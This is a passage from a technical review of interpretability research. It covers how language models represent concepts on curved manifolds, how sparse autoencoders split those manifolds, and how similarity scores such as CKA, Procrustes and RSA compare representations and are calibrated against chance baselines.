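The failure to find a curve for magnitude may come from how the numbers were grouped. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* reports that different model families encode numbers as nearly identical sets of waves in their input embeddings. Averaging everything from 100 to 999 into one value would mostly cancel waves shorter than that range. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found ordered structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B for smaller sets (digits, months and size adjectives). Each set had its own subspace, so there was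 no general direction for "more".

### Measuring a curve, on the circle and the disc

A common way to quantify a shape is to fit a curve and compute the share of variance it captures. If $\gamma_i$ is the point on the curve assigned to activation $x_i$, and $\mu$ is the mean, the share is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\gamma_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

The circle of radius 1 from the introduction captures all of its own variance, whereas the best straight line captures half. But a circle of radius 0.94 also captures 89% of the variance of the filled disc of radius 1.41 if each point of the disc is matched to the nearest point on the circle. A curve with more bends would capture even more. The test is stricter if the concept's value determines which point on the curve each activation is compared with, because that point may not be the nearest.

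Curvature measures how quickly a curve changes direction per unit of length. For a circle of radius $r$ it is $1/r$, so doubling all the activations halves it. The total turning, 360° for any circle, doesn't depend on scale. Both are hard to estimate from noisy points. With 150 points around a circle of radius 1, the direction should change by 2.4° per step, but random jitter of 0.01 in each coordinate causes errors of around 30°. So researchers must smooth the curve first, and the result depends partly on how much they smooth it. The disc has no single path to follow, so any curvature measured for it would depend on the curve someone drew through it.

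Persistent homology detects holes without fitting a curve. It connects every pair of points closer than a threshold $\varepsilon$, fills in each triangle whose three sides are connected, and records the thresholds at which each hole appears and disappears. For 150 evenly spaced points on the circle, a loop forms at $\varepsilon=0.04$, when neighbours connect, and lasts until about 1.73, the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the circle. The same number of points scattered over the disc are typically about 0.2 apart. Small holes appear at around that threshold but soon fill in, so the long-lived hole distinguishes the circle from the disc.

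An open curve has no hole, so persistent homology can't distinguish the character-count curve from a straight line or a filled disc. Stretching the circle into a thin ellipse keeps the hole but narrows it relative to the ellipse's length, so a little noise can close it. The evidence for a hole is also weaker when there are few points. For seven evenly spaced weekdays on a circle of radius 1, the hole lasts only from 0.87 to 1.95.

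### Testing a shape chosen in advance

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for comparing candidate shapes. The user specifies how far apart any two values should be. For a circular year, each date becomes a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the intended distance between two dates is

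$$d_{ij}=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=|y_i-y_j|.$$

The method then finds a linear map $W$ into a few dimensions, usually three, that makes the distances between mapped activations match the intended ones. The remaining mismatch on held-out activations is the stress,

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

With angles as the labels, the circle of radius 1 has zero stress, but the disc doesn't. Two points on the disc can have the same angle but lie at different distances from the centre, so their intended distance is zero but their actual distance is not.

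Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes on questions about time. Dates usually fitted a circle best, durations a line with logarithmic spacing, and twentieth-century historical events a semicircle. When the question changed from who was born first to who was born in a given season, the best fit at the end of the prompt changed from a circle to separate clusters. For the locations of cities, a sphere narrowly beat a cylinder and a flat map.

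The scores of different shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to choose between them. A control with randomised labels fitted much worse, so the activations do carry the values. But when a concept has few values, a good fit doesn't show that the activations have that shape. If the averages for seven weekdays were mutually perpendicular, with no order, some linear map would still send them to a circle in calendar order, or in any other order. New prompts about the same days would fit too. Holding out whole days, or shuffling their order, would be a stricter test.

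Adding noise to a two-dimensional subspace the method found reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on date questions, while noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. The link between fit quality and accuracy is less convincing: the correlation was about 0.5, but only among the three Llama models that performed above chance. Qwen2.5-3B fitted the circle for dates better than Llama 3.2 3B did. Yet it answered 36% of the date questions correctly, close to chance for a choice among three names, while Llama answered 81%.

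### Belief manifolds

A curve can also represent what a model infers from its prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions of the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations traced one curve when the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, and another when they varied its standard deviation.

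When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the centre of the model's predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. A separate linear probe for each mean was up to 99% accurate. However, a probe that distinguished 300 from 350 was less useful for pairs of means further from these, as expected if the means are represented along a curve.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500. They added half the difference between the average final-layer activations for 300 and 700. This moved the mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Following a curve fitted through the intermediate averages instead kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

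Curved beliefs don't make this failure inevitable. The logarithm of a normal distribution's probability for the number $x$ is

$$\frac{\mu x}{\sigma^2}-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant},$$

which is linear in the mean $\mu$. Averaging these scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original standard deviation. If the model's final scores had this form and depended linearly on the activation, the straight path would work perfectly. The widening must therefore come from the normalisation before the output, from scores that depart from the normal form, or from both. It's a useful warning about steering this model, but it doesn't show that uncertainty has to be represented on a curve.

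### Moving along a curve or in a straight line

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* made a similar comparison for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then took the square roots of the model's output probabilities, so that ordinary distances would reflect differences between distributions, and fitted another curve to the results.

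Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.89. The researchers conclude that the two curves have approximately the same geometry.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the values. If the averages for the 26 letters were all equally far apart in each space, with no alphabetical structure, the length of an alphabetical path through them would still be proportional to the number of steps, so the path lengths in the two spaces would correlate perfectly. Equal distances are plausible for the outputs, because when a model is confident, its distributions for distant letters barely overlap and are therefore almost equally far apart. The researchers also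 report a correlation of 0.99 for a network that predicts video of a car on a hill, but they computed the "output" distribution from distances between the network's activations, so the two curves weren't independent.

The steering results are more informative. To move from Tuesday to Friday, the researchers replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or a straight line. The most likely answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, but tended to jump between non-adjacent days along the straight line. The straight line's outputs were also, on average, 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as the curve's were. Part of the curve's advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the curve passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, which ought to produce those answers, while the straight line misses them. Straight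 segments through the same averages would be a fairer comparison.

The reverse experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers chose a path of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the activations they found followed the fitted curve fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. Many activations could give the same output, so the search could have ended far from the curve. But these results come from late layers, on tasks where the answer is the concept itself. As the introduction described, Gupta and colleagues found that the same model's output changed in jumps when they moved an early-layer activation around the weekday loop.

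### How sparse autoencoders split a manifold

A sparse autoencoder gives its directions non-negative weights, and training penalises it for using many at once. Three directions 120° apart can describe a circle exactly, with at most two active for any point, but the penalty is lower if only one is active. With $n$ evenly spaced directions and one active per point, the largest error on a circle of radius 1 is $\sin(\pi/n)$, which is 0.71 for four directions and 0.13 for 24. An autoencoder with enough directions can therefore reduce its training loss by covering the circle with many directions, each active on a short arc.

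Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on a circle and found this tiling. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of directions. They worried that an autoencoder could spend its directions on tiling a few common manifolds and miss rarer features. In their model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ directions falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta<\alpha$, the number of features that an autoencoder with $N$ directions discovers grows only as

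$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, an autoencoder with a hundred times as many directions finds only about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When the toy data also varied in distance from the origin, the loss levelled off early and the tiling disappeared. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude, dictionaries of different sizes covered the character-count curve with similar sets of features. Ten features were enough to reconstruct the 150 averages closely, with two or three active at a time. These results are some evidence against runaway tiling, at least for this concept.

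Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the manifold and describes every point on it. In shattering, each direction responds to its own small region. In dilution, many partly redundant directions overlap, some responding to narrow regions and others to wide ones. On artificial data with known manifolds, capture worked best when the autoencoder used about four directions per input. On language models, they mostly found dilution. In the summary *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, gives the example of a temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B, where one direction responds to cold weather at one end and another to extreme heat at the other.

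Anyone who reads the features one at a time will see separate topics instead of a temperature scale. Steering with a single feature may also push an activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model find different features, since a curve can be tiled equally well in many ways.

### Choosing the concept first

Most of these studies chose a concept, grouped activations by its value and averaged each group. This produces one point per value whether or not the model organises its activations that way. An average can also fall where there are no activations, as the average of points around a circle falls at its empty centre. If a model had separate counting curves for prose and code, averaging over both would give a third curve between them. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this limitation of their own averages.

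Researchers who choose the concept first can also miss a shape that exists. Gurnee and colleagues started with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They learned what to measure from dictionary features, which they found without labels. They then sorted the activations by character count and found the curve.

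Bhalla and colleagues tried to automate this step. They recorded which autoencoder features were active on each input and grouped those that were active together more or less often than chance would predict. Features that are rarely active together can still belong to the same curve, because each may detect only a narrow part of it. Engels and colleagues had grouped features by cosine similarity, which can miss detectors on opposite sides of a loop. The new method recovered the known manifolds in artificial data and found both familiar and new ones in Llama 3.1 8B. This largely answers the objection that researchers find only the shapes they look for, although someone still has to decide which groups form a meaningful shape. Bhalla and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the method because some features respond to mixed regions.

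They also admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Even a perfectly smooth curve becomes a cone with a sharp tip at the origin once a concept's strength is included as well as its value. Using "manifold" as shorthand for an ordered set of averages is harmless, but it becomes misleading when someone assumes that the points between those averages have meaning. The averages for character counts have little space between them, while a curve through seven weekdays consists almost entirely of points between averages.

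## Scores for how alike two representations are

Most of the measures so far describe one representation, whereas a similarity score compares two. The rows of the two activation matrices correspond, but the columns need not, because the seventh unit in one network has no special relationship to the seventh unit in another. Scores handle this in different ways, so they are invariant to different changes in the activations.

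### Four common scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares pairs of inputs instead of units. For each network, it tabulates the distance between the network's representations of every two inputs, then correlates the two networks' tables. The traditional version, described in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021), uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Two representations therefore count as the same if they rank all pairs of inputs identically from closest to farthest.

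Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) uses dot products instead of distances. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two representations, with the mean of each column subtracted. The tables of dot products are $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

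where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 exactly when some rotation or reflection, together with a uniform rescaling, turns one centred cloud into the other.

Procrustes distance finds that rotation explicitly and measures the remaining mismatch,

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F,$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections. Researchers often scale both clouds to a total size of 1 first. The squared distance is then $2-2s$, where the Procrustes similarity $s$ is the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. With this scaling, Procrustes and CKA agree on which representations are identical but not on how different the others are.

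Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations, averaged over inputs. It equals 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both, however much the larger distances differ. A variant called Jaccard similarity, which Cain used in the experiments on changes of coordinates, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both representations.

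### One stretched square, five answers

Let $X$ be the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let $Y$ be the same points with the first coordinate tripled. The matrices in the formula for CKA are then diagonal: $X^{\top}X$ has entries 4 and 4, $Y^{\top}X$ has 12 and 4, and $Y^{\top}Y$ has 36 and 4. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{144+16}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{1312}}\approx0.78,\qquad s=\frac{12+4}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{40}}\approx0.89.$$

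Canonical correlation, which ignores every invertible linear map, gives 1.

| Score | Square against stretched square |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.78 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | 0.87 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 |
| Canonical correlation | 1 |
| Overlap of two nearest neighbours | 1 |

The values for CKA, Procrustes and canonical correlation depend only on covariances, so they are the same for any cloud whose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The other two scores depend on the positions of individual points. Each corner's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent corners before and after the stretch, but in a densely filled cloud the stretch would replace about a third of each point's neighbours.

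CKA can fall much further when a layer has many units. The CKA between a representation and its whitened version equals $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/d}$, where PR is the participation ratio and $d$ is the number of units. For a layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 48, that is 0.11. The next layer's weights could undo the whitening completely, so a CKA of 0.11 doesn't show that two layers hold different information.

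### Turning a score into a distance

Suppose one network represents only an object's colour, another only its size, and a third both equally, and that colour and size are uncorrelated. The third network has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others, which have a CKA of 0 with each other. If we use 1 − CKA as a distance, the colour and size networks are each 0.29 from the third network but 1 from each other, so the path between them through the third network (0.58) is shorter than the direct distance.

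A true metric is symmetric, gives zero only for representations that count as the same, and obeys the triangle inequality, $d(A,C)\le d(A,B)+d(B,C)$. Williams and colleagues point out that clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality. If two networks are both close to a third, the inequality means that the first two can't be far apart, and an algorithm that puts all three in one cluster depends on this.

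Using the angle $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$ as the distance fixes this for CKA. The example then gives 45°, 45° and 90°, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues apply the same function to the average canonical correlation. They also give a general method, which is to choose a family of changes to ignore and take the smallest distance between $A$ and any changed version of $B$. The family must be a group, meaning that combining any two of its changes gives another change in the family, and each change can be undone by one in the family. Applying the same change to two representations must also leave the distance between them the same.

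These conditions are what make the triangle inequality work. Let $S$ be the change that best aligns $B$ with $A$, and $T$ the change that best aligns $C$ with $B$. Then

$$\lVert A-CTS\rVert\le\lVert A-BS\rVert+\lVert BS-CTS\rVert=\lVert A-BS\rVert+\lVert B-CT\rVert.$$

The last step holds because $S$ preserves distances. The right-hand side is $d(A,B)+d(B,C)$. Since $TS$ also belongs to the family, $d(A,C)$ is at most the left-hand side.

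If the allowed transformations only reorder units, the result is a strict metric that matches neurons one to one. Allowing rotations gives Procrustes distance, and allowing rotations after whitening gives the metric based on canonical correlations. Partial whitening gives a continuous range of metrics between those two. Linear regression doesn't give a metric because it isn't symmetric. The network that represents both colour and size predicts the colour network perfectly, but the colour network predicts only half of the other network's variance.

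Allowing all rotations can also make representations look too similar. If we flatten a convolutional layer into one row per image, the rotations include every shuffling of the grid positions, so scrambled feature maps count as the same as intact ones. Williams and colleagues therefore defined a metric that permits shifts of the whole grid but not shuffling. It also needed less data than the flattened version, which gave distances that were still rising when they had used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Published Procrustes distances for such flattened layers may therefore be too small.

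### When one high score guarantees another

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that a CKA close enough to 1 forces a good Procrustes fit. The quantity $1-s^2$ is the share of a representation's variance that the best rotation and rescaling of the other fails to reproduce. Written with the participation ratio, their bound implies

$$1-s^2\le\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\mathrm{PR}}},$$

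where PR belongs to the representation being predicted and $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two tables of dot products after rescaling. This rank is at most the sum of the two widths. A good Procrustes fit in turn guarantees a good linear regression, because a rotation with rescaling is one of the linear maps that regression can choose.

The guarantee is weak unless CKA is extremely high. For two layers of 512 units and a participation ratio of 48, $r$ can be as large as 1,024. A CKA of 0.99 guarantees only that the unexplained share is below 65%, and a CKA of 0.999 guarantees that it is below 21%. Actual fits can be much better than the bound. With the original square as the target, the bound for the stretched square is 66%, while the true unexplained share is 20%. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a faster rate for representations of fixed rank whose nonzero eigenvalues stay well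 above zero, but that condition is doubtful for language models, which have long tails of small eigenvalues.

There is no guarantee in the other direction. Suppose two networks use the same two uncorrelated features, with equal variance. The first network has $M$ copies of feature one and a single copy of feature two, and the second network has the reverse. Each splits the outgoing weights among the copies, so both compute the same function, and linear regression predicts either representation perfectly from the other. Their CKA is

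$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 0.6 for three copies, 0.2 for ten, and approaches zero as $M$ grows. Procrustes similarity falls more slowly, to 0.57 for ten copies. A low CKA can therefore mean only that two networks repeat their features a different number of times.

To remove this effect, Yamins and Nayebi define a corrected CKA in which every distinct feature counts once, at unit size. They prove that if two networks without redundant units have exact linear matches at two adjacent layers, their corrected score is 1. Computing this score requires a list of the network's distinct features, which researchers have for toy models but not for large ones.

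Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of score matters little for minimal networks trained on hard tasks, because in such networks linear similarity forces individual units to match as well. They leave open whether real networks are minimal enough for this to apply. In practice, the uncorrected scores agree only moderately. In a comparison they cite across a collection of models, regression, RSA and CKA correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.73.

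### How researchers test the scores

Since the scores disagree, researchers need cases where they already know which representations are more alike. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) made an early attempt at this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, arguing that a score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore other changes. They tested CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA (a weighted average of canonical correlations), mainly on the language model BERT.

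PWCCA was too sensitive to the random starting weights. For two BERT models with different starting weights, it gave a larger distance between their layer 7s than between layer 7 and any other layer within one model. CKA distinguished layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 despite the different starting weights, while Procrustes distinguished only layers at least four or five apart.

CKA had the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until each score showed a larger difference than it did between two training runs. Meanwhile, they tracked how accurately a linear probe classified a sentence's sentiment. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

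| Score | Components deleted before the score exceeded the baseline | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA is insensitive to such a deletion because it depends on the squared eigenvalues. Procrustes similarity becomes the square root of the share of variance that remains, while CKA becomes the square root of the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues that remains. Suppose a layer has 768 eigenvalues that fall as $1/i$. Deleting the smallest 97% of the components removes almost half of the variance, so Procrustes similarity drops to 0.72. CKA is still 0.99 because the largest few eigenvalues dominate the sum of squares.

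Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score's distances correlated with differences in accuracy. Averaged over the language tests, the rank correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. PWCCA did best on one test of 100 fine-tuned models that differed only in random seed but varied widely in accuracy on unusual sentence pairs, so some of its sensitivity to seeds reflected real differences between models. On a stress test about numbers, no score had a correlation above 0.13.

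*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between models trained with different seeds. Another three tests group models by the amount of label randomisation, the misleading shortcuts or the level of data augmentation in their training data. A score passes if it rates models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as the layers of one network get further apart.

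No score was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for vision, where researchers had rarely used it. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes show how much the ranking depends on the test.

| Test | Network | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
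|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in predictions | BERT | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Differences in predictions | ResNet18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Randomised labels | BERT | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Randomised labels | ResNet18 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Distance between layers | ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The rows for predictions and layers show rank correlations. The other rows show the area under a precision-recall curve. This area is 1 if the score separates the groups perfectly, and roughly equal to the share of pairs that come from the same group if the score does no better than chance.

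Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of score. The Procrustes column uses clouds scaled to the same size. Without that scaling, Procrustes distance separated the BERT models with randomised labels better, at 0.86 instead of 0.49, so the overall size of the activations must have differed between the groups. Converting Procrustes similarity into an angle, as Williams and colleagues recommend, didn't change any of the benchmark's published results for these networks. The conversion helps with clustering, but it can't improve a ranking because it never changes which of two pairs is more alike.

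The benchmark partly assumes its ground truth. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, but they note that models can behave identically while working differently inside. Apart from the layer test, the benchmark uses only the last hidden layer. The benchmark gives good reason to distrust a conclusion based on a single score, but it is a weaker basis for choosing a score for the middle layers of a large language model.

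### Comparing distances along the data manifold

All of these scores compare positions in activation space, so bending a surface can change them even if nothing on the surface stretches. For example, rolling a strip of paper $2\pi$ long and 1 high into a tube of radius 1 preserves distances along the paper, but the CKA between the flat strip and the tube is only 0.43. Nearest-neighbour overlap would stay close to 1, except along the edges that meet.

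*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) proposes metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares only distances along the surface that the activations form. MSA requires inputs that vary along a known manifold with $m$ coordinates. At each point $p$, let $J(p)$ be the matrix of rates at which the activations change with each coordinate. A small step $v$ in these coordinates then has squared length $v^{\top}G(p)\,v$ in activation space, where $G(p)=J(p)^{\top}J(p)$.

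To compare two networks at a point, MSA finds the directions in which the ratio of the two step lengths is largest and smallest. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_m$ are the largest and smallest ratios of squared lengths, the distance is

$$1-\sqrt{\lambda_m/\lambda_1},$$

and MSA averages it over the manifold. The strip and the tube have a distance of 0 because rolling preserves the length of every step. For a flat sheet stretched threefold along one axis, the ratios of step lengths run from 1 to 3, so the MSA similarity is 1/3, much lower than the CKA of 0.78.

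Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested MSA on small networks that sort points on a square into classes. Some had small initial weights, which lead to rich learning, and others had large ones, which lead to lazy learning. The rich and lazy networks were nearly identical according to Procrustes, but according to MSA they were much less alike than networks trained in the same way from different seeds. The rich networks had warped the square near the class boundaries. MSA also recovered a hierarchy of differences in learning regime, task and seed that RSA and canonical correlation did not.

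These results show that MSA can detect differences known to exist, but not that the differences it finds always matter to the computation. For example, a threefold stretch lowers MSA similarity to 1/3, even though the next layer's weights can cancel it. MSA also misses some differences because it compares only the ratios between directions at each point. A curve has only one direction at each point, so any two smooth curves whose speed is never zero have a similarity of 1. MSA therefore can't compare how two models space out the character counts or dates described in the previous section. It also can't detect when a network enlarges one region of a sheet equally in all directions. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that other distances between the matrices $G(p)$ could replace the one MSA uses, and some of those respond to scale.

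MSA needs the function the network computes and a well-described input manifold, whereas CKA and RSA need only a list of activations. To use MSA on images or text, researchers would have to choose a small slice of the possible inputs, for example by interpolating between a few of them.

### Twisting around a loop

If someone carries an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without turning it relative to the ground, it ends up pointing 90° away from its original direction. On a flat surface, it would return pointing the same way it started. Mathematicians call this net rotation holonomy, and it can be used to detect curvature without reference to the space around the surface.

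Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, apply the idea to activations. They move an input around a small closed loop, find the rotation that best aligns the neighbouring activations at each step, and multiply the rotations together into a matrix $H$. Their measure is

$$h=\frac{\lVert H-I\rVert_F}{2\sqrt d},$$

which runs from 0 for no net rotation to 1. CKA compares activations only at a fixed set of inputs, so it can't detect how a network's features rotate on the way from one input to another. In principle, two networks could have almost the same activations on a test set but different holonomy.

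The reported experiments don't establish that this happens. At each step, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis align two clouds of neighbouring activations, but they define both clouds as the same set, centred on the same point. The best rotation between a cloud and itself is no rotation, so the formula gives $h=0$ for every network. The values they report are mostly between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, about the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. In one experiment, a loop of zero size scored $3.1\times10^{-7}$, higher than the real loops, which scored about $2.4\times10^{-7}$. When they used separate neighbours for the two ends of each step, $h$ rose by about 0.22, but they attribute that to the mismatch between the neighbours.

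These problems also affect the paper's control experiment, in which two sets of activations had a CKA of 0.987 but the holonomy was still above zero. That result means little if loops of zero size also have a holonomy above zero.

The link to robustness is weak for a separate reason. Across four ways of training an image classifier, average holonomy correlated at 0.94 with accuracy under a simple adversarial attack, which alters images slightly to cause mistakes. But the adversarially trained networks, which had the highest holonomy, classified 68% of attacked images correctly and only 12% of normal ones, where guessing would get 10%. An attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate, so those figures need an explanation before anyone relies on the correlation. Across the 20 individual networks, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.28 after controlling for accuracy on normal images,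 and was not statistically significant.

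## Chance baselines: why wider and deeper models look more alike

Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1, but two unrelated representations rarely score 0. A measure's null baseline is the score it gives unrelated representations. For CKA, this baseline depends on the number of inputs and on how each representation's variance is spread across directions, so a score of 0.8 can indicate a close match in one experiment and no relation in another.

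### Two clouds with nothing in common

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations of $n$ inputs in layers of width $d$, and fill both with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA divides $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ by $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F$. Each of the $d^2$ entries of $Y^{\top}X$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers, and its square averages $n$, so the numerator is about $nd^2$. In $X^{\top}X$, the $d$ diagonal entries are sums of $n$ squares, each close to $n$, and the squares of the other entries again average $n$. The squared entries therefore add up to about $dn^2+d^2n$, or $nd(n+d)$. The same holds for $Y^{\top}Y$, which gives

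$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the chance baseline is 0.8 for 4,096 units and 0.33 for 512 units. Lowering it to 0.04 for 4,096 units takes about 100,000 inputs.

The high CKA score comes from the dot product of each input's activations with themselves. Random activations in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so both tables of dot products have large, similar values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. The matching diagonals raise the score.

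Real activations don't spread their variance evenly, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling one representation's inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio measured on the same inputs. The random matrices above have a measured participation ratio of about 819, which gives 0.8 again. But two layers of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 48 have a baseline of only 0.05. Width therefore matters only to the extent that wider layers spread their variance over more directions.

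Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If two representations of the same $n$ inputs are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, the expected overlap is about 0.01, regardless of width.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how misleading the CKA baseline can be in neuroscience, where recordings often have many more measurements than images. They compared image classifiers with human brain recordings, then shuffled the images on the brain side so that they no longer matched those shown to the classifiers. CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head. They recommend debiased CKA, which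 removes the contribution of the diagonal and averages about zero for unrelated data. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the correctly matched fMRI data, but it showed no alignment with MEG.

### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs. Even if the models share nothing, the highest of 768 scores will be above average, and it tends to be higher for deeper models because they have more pairs.

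In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) bound this effect. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. The square root of the logarithm grows slowly. Going from 144 pairs to 2,304 raises it by only a quarter.

The size of this effect depends on $\sigma$, which is small when there are many inputs. Shi and colleagues prove a formula which implies that debiased CKA between shuffled representations typically has a magnitude of about $1.4/n$ for $n$ inputs, or 0.0014 for 1,024. If the scores were independent and roughly normal, the highest of 768 would be around 0.004. The project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example with 128 inputs in which depth adds 0.156 to a baseline of 0.669, but the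 0.156 comes from the upper bound, not from a simulation.

For ordinary CKA, differences in baseline between pairs of layers are probably a bigger problem than luck. Taking the maximum tends to select pairs with a high baseline, and a deeper model is more likely to include a layer that produces such a pair.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the baseline directly. For one pair of representations, the procedure is as follows.

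1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input is paired with a random other one, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times, with $K$ usually between 200 and 500.
3. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With $K=200$, that is the 191st of 201.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

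$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$
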